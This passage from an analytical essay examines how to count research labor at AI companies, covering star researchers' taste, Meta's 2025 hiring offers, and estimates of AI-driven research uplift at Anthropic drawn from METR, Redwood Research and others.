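All of these calculations add people up, so a star who counts as 20 is worth exactly 20 ordinary researchers. That is reasonable if each person works on a separate problem, but less so when many people share the same computers and somebody has to decide which experiments to run.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an example in which a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a star gets insights from three. Although the star is only 50% better, no number of very good researchers can replace her, and hiring more of them hardly helps because they get the same insights.

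Pay can be a very poor guide to ability, because small differences in judgment can be worth a lot when a company spends heavily on compute. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute, choosing experiments that make it 2% more useful is worth $200 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers at leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. A modest difference in judgment could explain that gap, but so could trade secrets they bring from a previous employer or their work managing teams.

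In the AI Futures Project's model, research effort is taste times the number of experiments, so doubling taste has the same effect as running twice as many experiments. A company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. If new hires have the same mix of ability as existing staff, that average doesn't change, and the quality adjustment doesn't affect the growth rate.

An average probably understates the influence of the best people, since senior researchers often set the direction for everyone else. In the model, average research taste is about 1.09 times the median. If the best person in a thousand chose every experiment, the company would get 3.4 times as much from the same amount of computing.

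Suppose a company hires at random from an unchanging pool and lets its best researcher direct all the work. Growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 gives it a better chance of finding someone exceptional, and raises the best researcher's taste by about 30%. If the other staff contribute in proportion to their number, labor input grows 13-fold while headcount grows 10-fold.

But nobody can direct 10,000 people closely. Suppose fifty leaders can each double the output of at most 20 colleagues. In a company of 1,000, everyone then counts as two units of labor. If the company grows to 10,000, only 1,000 people count as two units and the other 9,000 count as one, so labor input rises from 2,000 to 11,000 units, or 5.5-fold. This is almost the same dilution as in the first example, though here the scarce resource is the leaders' attention rather than their output.

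At OpenAI's growth rates, a range of 5.5-fold to 13-fold puts r between about 1.2 and 1.75 if labor is the only input, and between 0.93 and 1.02 if computing is included. The way a company uses its best people therefore matters about as much as their ability.

### Measuring research taste

The factor of 3.7 is uncertain. The survey that the AI Futures Project consulted on the spread of taste had only 12 respondents, and the project describes many of the model's values as intuitive guesses. In the model, someone at the 90th percentile has about three times the taste of someone at the 10th. Professors' self-estimates imply a ratio ten times as large, although taste is only one part of productivity.

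An error in this factor becomes much larger when the model extends it beyond human ability. One of the model's milestones is an AI researcher that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median. If taste keeps multiplying at the same rate, this AI has 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste. The figure would be 8 if the best human had twice the median's taste, and 1,000 if the best human had ten times the median's taste.

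METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, does not treat taste and software engineering as separate skills in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It therefore predicts only when AI will automate research, not how fast progress would be afterward. METR warns that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

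Researchers have started to test taste directly. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE, in which experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research. When two researchers scored the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The agreement suggests that experienced researchers share a sense of what is promising, but it doesn't show that they are right, since the benchmark doesn't require anyone to carry out the proposals.

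*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* instead ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations and tests whether language models can predict the ranking. This ranking at least uses evidence from after publication. But like other citation measures, it is skewed by fame and omits unpublished work.

Neither test compares the best researcher with the median one. A company could make that comparison by asking many of its staff to rank the same planned experiments, running all of them, and calculating how much progress each person's top choices would have produced. The expense is an obstacle, because the company would have to run even the experiments its best people advised against.

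### What happens when a star dies or leaves

Unexpected deaths are the cleanest evidence on whether star researchers raise other people's output, because their timing is unrelated to how the research was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or early. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

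The collaborators would have lost nothing if researchers' contributions simply added up, and probably much more than 8% if the star had been directing all their work. Still, losing a star with 50 collaborators would mean losing the equivalent of 2.5 to 4 collaborators' output in addition to her own.

When a star scientist dies, her field may lose less than her collaborators do. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that people who had never worked with the star published more in the field after the death. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. An eminent scientist can apparently keep newcomers away, so part of her contribution displaces work that others would have done.

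*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) examined a much larger shock, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost excellent colleagues in their department did not become less productive as a result.

These studies suggest that adding up researchers' individual contributions is a fair approximation for university science, with a modest extra allowance for the help that stars give their collaborators. AI companies could be different because their researchers share computing power that a few senior people allocate, whereas a professor whose colleague dies still has her own grant and chooses her own projects.

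There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies, though many well-known researchers have changed jobs. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes several departures. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found a company. In the same month, Barret Zoph went from OpenAI to Google and Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Meta. Metz had rejoined OpenAI earlier that year after a period at the startup Thinking Machines Lab, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

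Such moves are harder to interpret than deaths because people choose when to leave. A researcher may leave because a project is failing or because she has just finished it, and in both cases progress would have changed even if she had stayed. Her new employer may also gain from what she knows about her old employer's experiments.

### Meta's offers of 2025

Meta came closest to testing the value of top researchers in the summer of 2025, when it tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their best people. According to Epoch AI, the pay packages for some OpenAI staff were allegedly worth $100 million.

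The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab who had spent 11 years at Meta. According to 凤凰网, it could have reached $1.5 billion with maximum bonuses and excellent stock performance. Tulloch declined it, then joined Meta a few months later. Kabir says a package of more than $1 billion recruited the researcher who left Meta in September 2026, but the amount Tulloch finally accepted has not been disclosed.

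At Anthropic's average cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026, the $1.5 billion Meta offered Tulloch would pay for about 1,000 people for a year. Most of that sum was conditional, and the offer makes sense if Meta thought one person's judgment could improve the use of a very large computing budget, so it doesn't imply that Meta expected him to do the work of 1,000 people.

Tulloch left after about a year. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he left only after Meta had launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. This illustrates the timing problem, since any slowdown at Meta afterward could be due to the end of a large project rather than to his departure.

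The results of the hiring campaign are mixed. 凤凰网 calls Meta's recent models competitive, which is what one would expect if the new researchers made a difference. But Meta also reorganized its research under a new leader and had a great deal of computing power, and the effect of the hires is hard to separate from these factors without a comparable company that did not hire stars. Other hires went badly. In October 2026, Meta parted ways with Virtue AI, an AI security company whose team it had brought in. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

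The success of some small teams gives some support to the idea that a few good people are enough. DeepSeek produced models close to the best American ones with a staff in the hundreds at most, if the available counts are roughly right, and Anthropic had only 85 people at the start of 2023. But these companies are famous because they succeeded, and many small teams of able people failed. DeepSeek could also build on papers that larger laboratories had published. A small team may also do well simply because its members duplicate less of each other's work, which would be evidence of a low λ rather than exceptional ability.

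The work a company gives its researchers can matter as much as whom it hires. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta drafted elite engineers in a unit of 6,500 people to label data, and that even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". A headcount includes all 6,500 people, and a perfect adjustment for ability would give the elite engineers extra weight even though labeling data required little of their ability.

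## Counting work done by AI systems: the 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Even a headcount perfectly adjusted for ability leaves out the work that AI systems do. This hardly mattered before AI tools could write much code, but models now write most of the code at the leading companies. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reports that the code each Anthropic contributor adds to the company's software per day was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Code per person therefore more than tripled in two quarters, while steady hiring would have increased the staff only about 1.6-fold.

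A count that includes this work is

labor input = people × uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done. As with quality, its log growth rate adds to that of headcount. If headcount grows 2.7-fold in a year and uplift doubles, labor grows 5.4-fold.

### From faster coding to research uplift

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and talk to each other. Kwa combines the two kinds of work with a Cobb-Douglas function:

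research output = C^c × O^(1−c)

C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and c is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If c is one-half and coding becomes four times as fast, output is multiplied by 4^0.5, so it doubles. With the same c, an eightfold increase in code multiplies output by about 2.8.

This function assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, the fourfold speed-up raises output less. A job with four hours of coding and four of other work would take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6, and even instant coding would only double output.

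Kwa avoids much of this uncertainty by starting from the amount of code produced instead of the speed of coding. The next table gives the results for an eightfold increase in code when c is one-half.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

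If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need coding to be enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The close agreement is partly luck, since the agreement is closest when code has increased about 7.4-fold.

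The share of researchers' time spent coding matters much more. Kwa uses one-half because most people asked found it reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of useful work. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Assuming that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa then estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project.

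Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 for coding tools alone. Help with other work would add to it. For example, speeding up that work by 30% would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Some colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### Faster researchers or more researchers

"Fourfold uplift" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes making everyone work four times as fast from hiring four times as many similar people. The speedup is worth more because extra people duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling staff increases progress only as much as doubling everyone's speed. Multiplying headcount by a speed uplift therefore understates the gain when λ is below 1.

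Some surveys instead ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The answers tend to be higher, because people take on tasks that wouldn't be worth the time without AI.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means research compute. With compute fixed, a fourfold labor uplift makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. In this model, software accounts for roughly two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs account for the rest, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

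Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 5.3. That figure depends heavily on the exponent for labor, which Redwood Research thinks could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.7. The required uplift is 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7, 21 if it is 0.3, and about 16 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

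Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence included training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

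Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Including the newer, unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

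METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate is less informative about messy work without clear answers, which includes much of research.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI help caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that everything else, including hiring and more research compute, caused the rest. If the pace doubled, progress without AI help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks the other factors played a larger role in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

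Hiring is also unlikely to explain the faster pace. A faster pace requires research input to grow faster than before, but Anthropic's headcount growth had slowed slightly. Its research staff may have grown at a different rate from its total headcount.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can check the 1.9 figure more easily than the 80% figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

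Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% share attributed to AI. Research compute is a separate input from training compute, and a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that counting the increase in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

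Redwood Research's formula shows why the correction is so large. Tripling both labor and research compute triples the speed of software progress, and on a log scale labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. One could still call AI the indirect cause of the whole gain if Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, but for estimating r, the extra chips count as compute.

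The answer also bears on whether researchers can make progress without more computing. A large acceleration caused by AI labor alone would be strong evidence against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing. The evidence would be much weaker if Anthropic also ran many more experiments during that time, or if AI helped researchers waste fewer of them.

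### The dispute over Anthropic's uplift figures

Anthropic's figures have been hard to reconcile. In a March 2026 staff survey, the median employee reported a fourfold uplift. In April, the company judged that AI was well short of doubling its overall progress, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

Redwood Research doubted both figures. Its best guess for the actual uplift was only about 1.55, and it thought an uplift of 40 would far more than double progress. However, the same formula gives 40 as the uplift needed to double progress if labor's exponent is about 0.25. That corresponds to a 75% weight on computing, the top of the range Ho and Whitfill considered for OpenAI. So the disagreement over what it takes to double progress could be mostly about how much computing matters.

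By August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

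The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic first wrote in its share registration that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met that threshold, basing this on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

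Working backward from METR's finding gives the highest estimates of uplift. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software progress must be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and research compute matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that the uplift needed by November is perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

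Cotra's figure is above nine because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep software progress at twice its old pace, total research input must also grow twice as fast. With equal weights and Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, that means growing by 2.15 log units a year instead of 1.08. If computing and hiring continue as before, uplift must make up the whole difference by growing almost ninefold every year.

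A smaller acceleration would require far less uplift. This calculation uses Redwood Research's formula, which ignores the extra difficulty of later ideas, and assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that research compute did not change. If the pace of progress doubled, the uplift is 4.2. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's estimate with all developers, the uplift is about 2, close to Kwa's figure for coding.

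Staff surveys are weak evidence for choosing between these numbers. In METR's early trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) warns that its later survey of technical workers may have the same problem, and notes that its own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the sample size and question framing of the company's survey.

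People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Experiments to measure that help have become harder to run. When METR repeated its trial, some developers refused to take part or left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore considers its newer estimate of AI's help a likely lower bound.

### How leaving out AI labor changes measured productivity

If an analyst counts only people, the work that AI does shows up as higher productivity of human researchers, even though they may be no better at research than before. At Anthropic's hiring rate, a doubling of the pace of progress reduces the yearly fall in progress per person from 63% to 26%.

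The next table adds AI labor. It assumes that the growth rate of software efficiency doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 a year, while staff grew 2.7-fold and computing fourfold. Each row after the first also assumes that uplift rose from 1 to the stated value during the year. Computing has a weight of 0.67 when r includes both inputs.

| Uplift after one year | Growth of labor | Change in progress per unit of labor | r with both inputs | r if labor is the only input |
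|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.7-fold | −26% | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 6.7-fold | −70% | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 13-fold | −85% | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 27-fold | −93% | 1.09 | 0.67 |

These values of r are useful only for comparing the rows, because progress was not steady and its pace doubled during the year. The differences between rows are far larger than any plausible adjustment for the ability of human staff would produce. With labor as the only input, leaving out AI can even put r on the wrong side of 1.

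Counting AI systems as research labor risks double counting, because they run on chips. If a company classes the computing for its coding agents as research compute, the same chips raise research compute (K) directly and labor (L) through uplift. An analyst who counts the agents as labor should limit K to the computing that runs experiments.

### Measures that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. Several would help count labor, including the number of researchers on each team. That count would exclude product developers and business staff, whose inclusion is the biggest problem with existing headcounts.

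A falling number of researchers could mean that AI is replacing them, but Chan and colleagues warn that the number could stay high or even rise until automation is complete. People become more valuable when AI does everything except what only they can do.

Companies would also report how widely performance varies among researchers, using evidence such as salaries, completed goals or the computing power each person controls. If AI helps some people much more than others, the spread should widen, and a quality adjustment based on older data would then understate the differences between researchers.

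Another proposal is to record how researchers spend their time, using software that sorts their activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. This would supply the time share that Kwa had to assume. It would also help estimate the elasticity between code and other work, because researchers would now spend 17% of their time coding if the elasticity were 0.5 and 83% if it were 2. The software can't record time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and employees may object to the monitoring.

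Capital's share of research spending is the easiest of these to calculate. It is the cost of research computing divided by all research costs, and it should rise as AI takes over work from people. It could also rise because chips became more expensive or the company ran larger experiments, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading it alongside a breakdown of how the company uses its computing. Growth in the part used to run internal AI agents would be a better sign of automation.

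Anthropic now publishes something close to that breakdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how the company allocates its computing, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Campbell (2026) gives the last figure as 26% in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

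That percentage differs from the uplift in output. If AI did 26% of the necessary work and people did the rest at their old speed, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. The actual uplift could be higher because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, or lower because some of the work AI leads may be worth little.

No leading company appears to publish how many researchers it has on each team, how much their performance varies or how they use their time. Capital's share can only be estimated roughly from financial accounts, which combine research spending with the cost of serving customers.
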